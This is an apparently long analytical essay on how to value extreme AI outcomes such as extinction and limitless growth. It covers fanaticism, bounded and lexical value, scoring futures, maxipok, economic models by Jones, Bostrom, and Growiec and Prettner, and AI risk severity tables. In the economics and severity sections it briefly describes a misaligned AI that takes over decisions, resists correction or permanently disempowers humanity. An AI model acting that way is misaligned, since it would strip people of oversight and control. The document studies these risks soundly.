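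To see the first problem, suppose humanity already has a 50% chance of the enormous future and a 50% chance of extinction. People can either raise the chance of the enormous future by one in a million or add 1 unit of happy life whatever happens. The change in probability falls in the middle of the range, so tail discounting doesn't remove it. It is worth 1,000 units against 1, just as before, and people who refused the original long shot must now accept an equally slim one. Choices about superintelligence are usually like this, with a project slightly changing a risk that is already substantial. Hardly anyone thinks extinction is certain unless a particular project succeeds.

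Someone could avoid this by also ignoring small differences between probabilities, but that creates the circle. Imagine that one of a million numbered balls, drawn at random, will decide how much happy life there is, and that every ball stands for the same large amount. A trade adds 1 unit to every ball and takes a million units from ball 1. This looks like an improvement to someone who ignores anything with a one in a million chance. The same trade then looks like an improvement for ball 2, and for each ball after it. After a million of these apparent improvements, every ball has gained a million units and lost a million, so the person is back at the start.

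Rethink Priorities defends a more modest version, in which rounding down to zero can sometimes be justified because evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability. The argument is persuasive when someone claims a 1 in 10^100 chance of a cosmic paradise, because nobody could have evidence for that figure rather than one a billion times smaller. It doesn't justify rounding down small probabilities that people know well, such as the odds of winning a lottery.

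### Stochastic dominance

A third proposal needs neither a limit nor a threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Almost everyone agrees that people should choose an option that dominates the alternatives. The principle uses only the order of the outcomes and their probabilities, so it works on an ordinal scale.

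On its own, the principle can't settle the running example, because the safe option gives a better chance of at least 1 unit (100% against 0.0001%), while the long shot gives a better chance of at least a billion (0.0001% against 0%). It also can't settle much easier cases, such as whether a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 51% chance of saving 10.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that stochastic dominance can rank far more options for people who care about the total value in the world. They are very uncertain about the parts they can't affect, such as how many other civilisations exist or whether the lives of wild animals have been good or bad. This uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it wouldn't otherwise.

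Suppose the value of everything else in the universe follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with very thick tails. That value has a 50% chance of lying between minus 1 million and plus 1 million units, and a small chance of lying far outside that range. The table shows how much each option raises the chance that the universe's total value reaches a given level, compared with certain extinction.

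| Total value of at least | Safe option (chances in a billion) | Long shot (chances in a billion) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 million | 3 | 31 |
| −1 million | 159 | 250 |
| 0 | 318 | 500 |
| 1 million | 159 | 750 |
| 10 million | 3 | 968 |

In the row for a total of 0, the safe option raises the total to at least 0 only if everything else falls short by no more than 1 unit, which has a probability of about 318 in a billion. The long shot does so if it succeeds and everything else falls short by no more than a billion units, which has a probability of one in a million times about a half, or 500 in a billion. The long shot is also more likely to reach every level that the table leaves out, so it dominates, and people who reject expected value would still have to take it.

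The result changes if people know more about the rest of the universe. If there is a 50% chance that its value lies between minus 10,000 and plus 10,000, the safe option raises the chance of reaching 0 by about 32,000 in a billion, while the long shot raises it by 500 in a billion. Neither option dominates, so people may choose either. With this type of distribution, the long shot starts to dominate when the middle range, which has a 50% chance of containing the value, is about 1.45 million units wide. If the long shot had a one-in-a-trillion chance of success and a correspondingly larger prize, that range would have to be about a million times wider. Tarsney's approach therefore requires people to take some long shots but lets them turn down the most extreme ones.

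Dominance can also rank some options when expected value is undefined. A Cauchy distribution has no expected value, because the contributions from its two tails don't add up to a definite sum. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution like this for humanity's future. If so, expected value can't rank any real options, but dominance can still rank two of them, as the table shows.

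The drawback is that a choice on Earth depends on how much people know about distant galaxies. Tarsney accepts that this looks implausible at first but defends it. It would still be odd if a telescope that told us more about life elsewhere made it reasonable to stop taking risks for the sake of humanity's future. Bounded value functions have a similar drawback, except that they make the choice depend on how much value the galaxies contain.

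### Lexical priority

Lexical priority, described earlier, ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. No amount of a lower good outweighs any amount of a higher one, so the lower good matters only when options are tied on the higher one.

Both futures in the running example contain the same good, happy life, so lexical priority doesn't affect their ranking unless they also differ in kind. If the enormous future would have experiences of a higher sort that no human can have, and those come first, the long shot ranks higher even if its chance of success is one in a trillion. If avoiding extinction comes first instead, the safe option ranks higher even if the long shot has a 99.9999% chance of success. The lower good would almost never count, because any two real options are likely to differ at least slightly in their chance of the higher one.

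Lexical views are most popular in debates about population. Many philosophers want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of mediocre lives is better than any number of great ones. They can avoid it by holding that some number of great lives, say 1,000, is better than any number of mediocre lives. Barrington describes an argument by Jacob Nebel that small probabilities make this view hard to maintain. Suppose a billion people each have a one in a million chance of a great life and otherwise won't exist, and the chances are linked so that exactly 1,000 of them will get great lives. A guaranteed mediocre life would plausibly be better for each person. But if everyone gets what is better for them, the result is a billion mediocre lives instead of 1,000 great ones, which is worse on the lexical view. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has suggested avoiding this problem by treating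 the one in a million chance as zero, but Barrington argues that combining this with a lexical view creates further problems.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

A partial order ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unlimited value and goods that people can't measure against each other as two of the four main challenges to expected utility.

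One way to build a partial order is to use a range of value functions and rank two options only if all the functions agree. For example, someone might think that any k between 1,000 and a billion is reasonable in the bounded function above. The functions with a low k favour the good future and those with a high k favour the long shot, so the pair stays unranked. If the long shot had a one in a trillion chance of success, every function would favour the good future. If it had a 1% chance, every function would favour the long shot. (Anyone who finds that reckless should allow lower values of k.)

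Leaving some outcomes unranked reflects disagreement, but it gives no guidance in exactly the cases where people want it. It also allows a series of reasonable choices to leave someone worse off. If the good future becomes 1% better, it's still unranked against the long shot. Someone could therefore swap the improved future for the long shot, then swap the long shot for the original good future. Neither swap breaks a rule, but the person ends up with a clearly worse future than they started with. They can avoid this by ruling out the second swap when they make the first.

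*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) allows for such gaps. It concludes that a range of attitudes to extreme risks can be rational, but that the most thorough forms of fanaticism and of its opposite are not. The most thorough opponents of fanaticism run into problems like the circle of a million trades. If this is right, two people rating superintelligence can disagree about a long shot without either being irrational.

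### Scoring a future as a fraction of the best

Because value may have no upper limit, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) bases the top of its scale on how good a future humanity could actually reach. Extinction scores 0, assuming that nothing of moral value takes humanity's place. The "best feasible future" scores 1 and sits at the 99.99th percentile, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one. A future above 0.9 is a eutopia, and one above 0.5 is mostly great.

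As with the office tool, gambles fix the scores between extinction and the best feasible future. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between those two, and further 50–50 gambles fix the other scores. The method works only for moral views that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so it excludes views with lexical priority or only a partial order.

Suppose the enormous future in the running example is the best feasible one. People who value every happy life equally give the good future a score of one billionth, so the long shot, which scores one millionth, beats it. People who would rather keep the good future thereby give it a score above one millionth. The score expresses a decision about the gamble, so it can't be the reason for that decision. People can use the score to make their other judgements consistent with it.

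#### Why most futures might score low

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the scale on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They compare having this for certain with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. An online summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, reports that their intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia, which would give it a score above 0.1, though they think this intuition is wrong.

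One of their arguments is that a single flaw can ruin a future that otherwise looks ideal. Its people might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well. They could be perfectly content and never notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by multiplying several factors, each between 0 and 1, instead of averaging them. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average of 0.73, but the product is

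0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03.

If a future's score is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average score is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. These low scores result from assuming that the factors are independent. If a wise society tends to get everything right and a foolish one everything wrong, high scores are much more common.

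The other argument is based on how easily a future can score well on each of the main types of moral view. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score about one 20-billionth. Filling all of them wouldn't guarantee a high score either, because the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than nearly all the others.

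Bounded views sound more generous. But if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, they behave like linear views in practice, for the reason given earlier. A limit on humanity's own contribution avoids this, at a cost that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider serious, since such a view can favour an option that another one stochastically dominates. It then matters how the view combines good and bad things:

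- It can apply the limit to goods and bads separately. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, and an equally intense hell around one star gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation with 10^22 star systems, all of them wonderful except for one hell, then scores at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- It can subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit to the result. One hell among 10^22 paradises then makes almost no difference, and most decent futures can score well. But if a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel a million galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star lifts the whole from 0 to a mostly great future.

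Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow set of views lets most good futures score high, and that those views aren't very plausible. One reader of the summary suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, which removes the sudden jump. The reply was that this has other problems, including a tendency to favour extinction. The objections to each view have some force, but the narrowness of the set is a weaker objection, because many formulas can describe the value of a future and it would be no surprise if only a few matched common sense.

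#### Comparing scores between moral views

People who are unsure which moral view is right might want to average the scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how badly this can go. They compare a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. In their illustration, the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on two bounded views. The worst future scores −1, except on the view without a lower limit, where it scores −10,000. If the dystopia is the worst future, the plans have these expected scores:

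| Moral view | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limited above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limited above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The average is about 0.53 for the cautious plan and −333 for the ambitious one. But this assumes that the distance from 0 to 1 represents the same amount of value in all three views. One could equally assume that the worst future is as bad in the linear view as in the view without a lower limit. The linear scores must then be multiplied by 10,000, which changes the averages to about 167 for the cautious plan and 1,667 for the ambitious one. This reverses the ranking, although the futures are the same. Scores between 0 and 1 make sense within a moral view, but they don't provide a common unit for people who disagree about morality.

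#### What a low score means

The ends of the scale are less clearly defined than they seem. Another reader of the summary asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, because if so, the scale might extend far beyond 1. The reader also noted that "extinction" could mean a violent end or a gentle decline over a million years, and that these should hardly get the same score. The authors agreed that they should at least have specified extinction in the near term.

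The top of the scale can also move. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, that discovery reduced the score of every future confined to our galaxy to less than a billionth of what it had been, even though those futures were just as good as before.

For this reason, reading a score near 0 as "almost as bad as extinction" would be a mistake. Moorhouse has warned against it, pointing out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best achievable value could still be far better than today's world, and that all the joy and freedom in it would be real. The score measures how much humanity missed, which helps in choosing between plans but gives little indication of what life would be like.

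### Maxipok and its critics

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In effect, a catastrophe scores 0 and everything else scores 1. In the running example, the safe option is certain to be OK and the long shot has a one in a million chance, so the rule favours the safe option. It never produces infinite or undefined values, and nobody has to estimate how good the best future would be. The drawback is that all OK futures count the same.

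Forethought's paper shows how this can go wrong. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse for ever, and so reduce the value of the future by 5%. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The effect of setting up the government is

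(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old) = 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04.

Maxipok counts only the first term, so it recommends the government even though the world would be better off without it. If the risk were 6%, however, the first term would be 0.06 and the government would be worth having. The rule does least harm when the risk of catastrophe is large compared with the differences between the futures that avoid it.

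Bostrom has similarly written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought calls the claim that they do "Dichotomy" and rejects the main reasons for believing it.

Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. One economic argument for this is that people run out of selfish uses for their money as they get richer, so they might end up spending most of the resources in the cosmos on doing good, even if they only weakly want to. Forethought replies that people may have mistaken moral aims and spend their galaxies on endless temples, or may compete without limit to be the richest. An immortal dictator might understand what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

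A low upper limit on value would also support Dichotomy, because most surviving civilisations would get close to that limit. But if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, futures can still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

The last reason is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a civilisation which doesn't pursue it achieves almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin, and Forethought remains agnostic about whether this is true. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them, and pleasure may do the same.

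Forethought argues that futures can score between the extremes, even if most score near 0 and a few score near 1 as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, because different groups may share the universe. If people who pursue the best use of resources control 30% of the galaxies and everyone else wastes theirs, the future scores about 0.3. Someone who raises their share to 31% has improved the future without preventing any catastrophe. Such changes could last, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and star systems may be easy to defend once someone holds them.

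To illustrate how much people could gain by improving the futures in which humanity survives, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, assumes an 80% chance of survival and an average score of 0.1 out of 1 for those futures. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill admits that it's less clear whether anyone can do much to improve surviving futures, and calls this the strongest argument against giving that goal priority.

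The best reply on behalf of preventing catastrophes came from a reader of the online summary, who turned the fragility of value against its authors. If a great future requires people to get a hundred things right, they will still get most of them wrong after any improvement we make now. The worlds that matter most are then those where survivors would find their own way to a great future. Suppose it's equally likely that survivors would reach only 10^−10 of the best future and that they would reach all of it. Making the poor future ten times better adds

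0.5 × 9 × 10^−10 = 4.5 × 10^−10.

Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one in a million adds about

0.5 × 10^−6 = 5 × 10^−7,

which is more than 1,000 times as much.

MacAskill responded that this depends on the number of factors. The argument works with a hundred factors but may not with five, because a civilisation might get four right and need help with the last. If that factor were 0.5, correcting it would double the value of the future. The argument also assumes that survivors would develop good values and act on them. The argument doesn't work if they would score well only because value has a low limit, since comparing the stakes on a bounded view with those on a linear one again raises the problem of a common unit.

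The reply is strong against small improvements to futures that would stay poor anyway, but it doesn't justify a scale with only two scores, because somebody still has to decide which futures are OK, and that requires a finer scale. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, a world that settled permanently for the common-sense utopia would lose 99.99% of what it could have achieved on the linear view, but only 20% on the bounded views. Losing 99.99% sounds like a drastic loss of potential, and so an existential catastrophe, whereas a world that lost 20% would be OK.

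## Economic models that weigh extinction against explosive growth

Economists rate the extreme outcomes by welfare, the total utility that people get from their lives. They start from what people will pay for a little more safety and how much a little more income is worth to them, rather than from a description of the best feasible future. This method assigns a definite number to extinction and, under common assumptions, to limitless wealth.

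### What a year of life is worth

The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one death among them. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. American government agencies use similar figures when they assess safety rules.

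In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones divides the $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times that.

The other ingredient is how much people gain from becoming richer. Extra money matters less to people the more they already have, and the usual formula for this is

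u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c. Jones gives death a utility of 0 and picks the constant ū so that a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6.

| γ | Utility | Today | Ten times today's consumption | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
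| 1 | 6 + ln c | 6 | 8.3 | No limit |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

Suppose superintelligence will either kill everyone or make consumption infinite. With γ at 2, the gamble is worth taking if the probability p of extinction satisfies

(1 − p) × 7 + p × 0 > 6,

so p must be below 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With γ at 3, the limit is 1 − 6/6.5, or about 8%.

With logarithmic utility, utility has no upper limit, so enough growth justifies almost any risk. If today's utility is 6, a 50% chance of extinction is acceptable when success would raise utility above 12, which takes about 400 times today's consumption. A 90% chance is acceptable when success would raise utility above 60, which takes about 3 × 10^23 times today's consumption.

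The good outcome, infinite wealth, therefore has a finite score only if γ is above 1. That score is not far above today's, and scores level off as consumption grows. With γ at 2, a thousandfold rise in consumption scores 6.999 and a millionfold rise scores 6.999999.

People with different incomes should also rate the same gamble differently. When γ is 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the average has a utility of 3 and should accept up to a 57% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Someone who consumes four times the average has a utility of 6.75 and should accept a risk of less than 4%.

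### How much risk growth can justify

The 14% cutoff assumes that consumption would not grow without AI. In Jones's fuller model, consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway. This ordinary growth takes people much of the way to the ceiling, so AI has less to add, and the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 14% to 7.1%. Houlden (2024), in an online extension of the paper, likewise finds that the possibility of growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

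The fuller model assumes a death rate of 1% a year and discounts later years by 1% a year, after allowing for births. The extinction risk comes all at once, when people start using the AI. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in four cases.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
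| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, going from very fast growth to infinite consumption adds little benefit. Halving the death rate matters far more, because the benefit of longer lives isn't capped in the way the benefit of consumption is. Extra years of life can also be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away.

In a simpler model in the same paper, people choose how long to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1% chance of losing it then cancels out the 10% gain. With logarithmic utility, they continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and run a 33% risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they stop after four and a half years. By then they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the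 risk is 2% a year, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both annual risk figures are made up for illustration, so the useful result is how abruptly the answer changes between them.

### Counting years instead of money

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point about longer lives much further. Bostrom counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

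(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any extinction risk below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, which doesn't mean that people should accept it. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so an extra year seems to be worth less to people who already have many. He allows for this with a curve like the one for consumption, but with a γ of only 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. That curve, applied directly to 40 and 1,400 years, lowers the limit only to about 93%. If the value of a long life had a ceiling instead, and 40 years got a person halfway there, the limit would be about 49%. The choice of curve matters as much for years as it did for money, and there is no direct evidence for which one is right because nobody has ever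 had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

A choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it leaves out the option of waiting for the technology to become safer. When Bostrom adds this option, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, because people keep dying of other causes during the wait. A long delay is best when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

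### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

The models so far treat extinction as a single gamble. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow it to come later, too. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and they assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, since slow human decisions would hold it back. After a takeover, the AI may be misaligned from the start. It may also begin with good goals that later go wrong, and then resist correction. If each of these has a 30% chance, the probability of doom after a takeover is

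0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

Their main case has growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and a discount rate of 3%.

| Danger | When to accept it if γ is 2 | When to accept it with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| A single risk at the takeover | Below about 1 in 100,000 | Below about 45% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | If it is at least 379 years away | If it is at least 42 years away |
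| A risk that rises with consumption | Never | If it rises slowly enough |

The 1 in 100,000 is far below Jones's 7.1%, although γ is 2 in both cases, mainly because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which people can survive. With γ at 2, utility is then 1 − 1/c, where c is now consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times the minimum, so life today has a utility of 0.99998 out of a possible 1, and even infinite wealth could add almost nothing.

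That starting point also implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, whereas Jones uses six, based on the value of a statistical life. If people started at seven times the minimum, the same formula would give six, and the acceptable risk would rise to about 8%. The 1 in 100,000 figure is therefore weak evidence that AI must be almost perfectly safe. The assumed gap in utility between life and death matters just as much as the choice of γ, which gets most of the attention in these papers.

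Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds because consumption is growing by 30% a year. At that rate it multiplies by eight in about seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it keeps people about seven years behind where they would otherwise be.

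### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3%.

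The optimal amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over the next ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP each year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other values, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is zero in a third of them.

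The 15.8% seems too high, given the value of life that the model starts from. Over ten years it costs about $134,000 per person, while a cut of 0.33 percentage points in the risk of death is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to compare one year's cost with benefits that take ten years of spending to achieve. If we count all ten years of cost, the optimal spending from the same equation is zero at a risk of 1%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. The simulations appear to have the same problem. The basic argument still holds, because cheap and effective safety work is clearly worth paying for, but the precise percentages are unreliable. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

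Nobody has measured how far a given amount of safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model built around this uncertainty, in which an AI company has to divide its computing power between serving customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. If the company develops AI at full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of it is 75%, based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Suppose the company instead puts all its computing power into safety first, then follows its original development path some months late. Even if safety research is only just effective enough for this plan to meet its limits on risk and delay, the chance of losing control falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

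Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, without converting one into the other. The missing conversion hardly matters here, because anyone who thinks losing control is even remotely as bad as dying would accept the plan.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The same formula that caps utility in good outcomes can leave it with no lower limit in bad ones. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is negative when consumption is below a seventh of today's level, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

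In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) starts from the fact that extreme disasters are too rare for people to learn their probabilities from experience. Once economists allow for this ignorance, the distribution of possible losses tends to have a fat tail, in which the probability of ever larger losses shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman's admittedly crude guess was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over the next two centuries or so, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

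Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that halves consumption some number of times, and that the probability of exactly n halvings is proportional to 1/n². Twenty halvings are a quarter as likely as ten, but they leave people with about a thousandth as much to consume, which counts as about a thousand times as bad when γ is 2. Twenty halvings therefore add about 250 times as much to the expected loss as ten do, and thirty add far more again. Because these contributions keep growing, the expected loss is infinite, like the expected prize in the St Petersburg gamble.

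Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, an extra unit of consumption in such a future has infinite expected value. People should then pay any price today to secure it, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. This happens for logarithmic utility and for higher values of γ.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes a limit on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life. The limit is presumably very large, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If the worst possible loss in the example is 1,000 units, the expected loss is about 0.8. If it is a million units, the expected loss is about 330 with the same probabilities. In Jones's models, the worst outcome is death, which is rated 0, so nobody can lose more than 6, and the expected loss from a 1% chance of catastrophe is at most 0.06.

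In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. The economist Robert Pindyck objected that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable as people get poorer. If that value is limited, even a fat tail gives a finite answer. Weitzman (2011) was by then far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the particular mathematics.

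The critics are right that the infinity comes from a formula economists designed for ordinary changes in income. Even if economists remove the infinity, they still have to put a number on how bad the end of civilisation would be, and that is the number they most need for superintelligence.

### From small risks to the death of everyone

The evidence behind these models comes mostly from people who face small risks and have ordinary incomes, so it can't show which curve is right for extreme outcomes. To remove a 1% risk of death, a person would permanently give up about 5.7% of consumption if γ is 2, 5.5% if γ is 3, and 5.8% with logarithmic utility. No survey of what people pay for safety could reliably tell these figures apart. Yet the acceptable risk for infinite wealth is 14% if γ is 2, 8% if γ is 3, and anything short of certainty with logarithmic utility.

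Economists also estimate γ from other choices, and Growiec and Prettner report that the estimates tend to be above 1. But nobody has observed people with a thousand times today's consumption. A curve with a γ of 2 up to ten times today's consumption and a γ of 1 beyond that would fit the same observations and put no upper limit on utility. Jones prefers a γ above 1 partly because a γ of 1 or less would mean accepting any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, which he finds unappealing. That is a reasonable judgement, but it means he chose the curve partly from an intuition about the gamble he uses it to rate.

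The method also treats the death of everyone as many separate deaths. Under it, a 10% chance that all of humanity dies is no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of people, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones points out that many people would consider the first much worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

Another assumption is that a bad outcome kills everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones's papers assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk would rise from 14% to 25% if the superintelligence left people alive with a utility of 3, and would fall to 1% if it created a future of suffering with a utility of −93.

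Future generations affect the results only if the modeller includes them. Population size makes no difference in Jones's simplest model, because it multiplies gains and losses equally. In the spending model, adding one future generation as large as the present one raises recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments don't need to add future generations, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also warn that giving great weight to future people would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which democratic governments could not demand.

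Giving the future more weight doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later generation, and with so little discounting those extra people largely determine the result.

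Bostrom's figure of 97% for the highest acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on counting only people alive today. If superintelligence gave 8.2 billion people an extra 1,360 years each, they would gain about 10^13 years of life. Bostrom's lowest estimate of the lives that extinction would prevent is 10^16, or 10^18 years if each lasts a century. If we count those lives too, and assume that future people would eventually get a safe superintelligence if today's generation waited, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 1 in 90,000.

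## Severity levels in AI risk assessments, company policies and law

People deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release usually work with a table of severity levels, which sorts harms by deaths, money lost or other damage. They rarely begin by valuing humanity's whole future. The tables differ widely in how severe a harm must be to reach the top level, which groups all worse harms together.

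### Six levels of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has one of the most detailed severity tables. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. An assessor thinks of ways an AI system could cause harm and gives each scenario a Harm Severity Level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. A matrix then combines the two levels into a risk rating from 0 to 9.

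| Level | Deaths | Damage | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | The 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | The Second World War |
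| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A third world war |

The full table also has rows for lost jobs, environmental damage, international conflict and social disorder.

The steps get larger towards the top. Wisakanto and colleagues set the limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), starting from 21. Level 1 ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714, and level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270. They round these limits to 20, 700 and 40,000. They chose growing steps to reflect how harm from AI can spread through society, from a local accident to a threat to civilisation.

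By the same formula, level 6 would end at about 117 billion deaths. That is 14 times the number of people alive, so no event could rank above level 6 by killing people who exist today. If the formula continued and the table also counted the future lives in Bostrom's three estimates, extinction would be at level 8, 13 or 18.

Level 6, the top level, runs from 500 million to 8.2 billion deaths, a factor of about 16, while level 5 spans a factor of more than 140. But level 6 mixes different kinds of outcomes. A war that kills 500 million people leaves more than 7 billion survivors, who might recover within a few generations. Wisakanto and colleagues also include an AI that robustly disempowers humanity, the collapse of the global ecosystem, and an economy in which AI captures nearly all the value. Extinction falls in this level too. An assessor deciding only whether to release a model may not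 need to separate these outcomes, since each is a strong reason not to release it. The table doesn't help someone who has to choose between a risk of war and a risk of permanent disempowerment.

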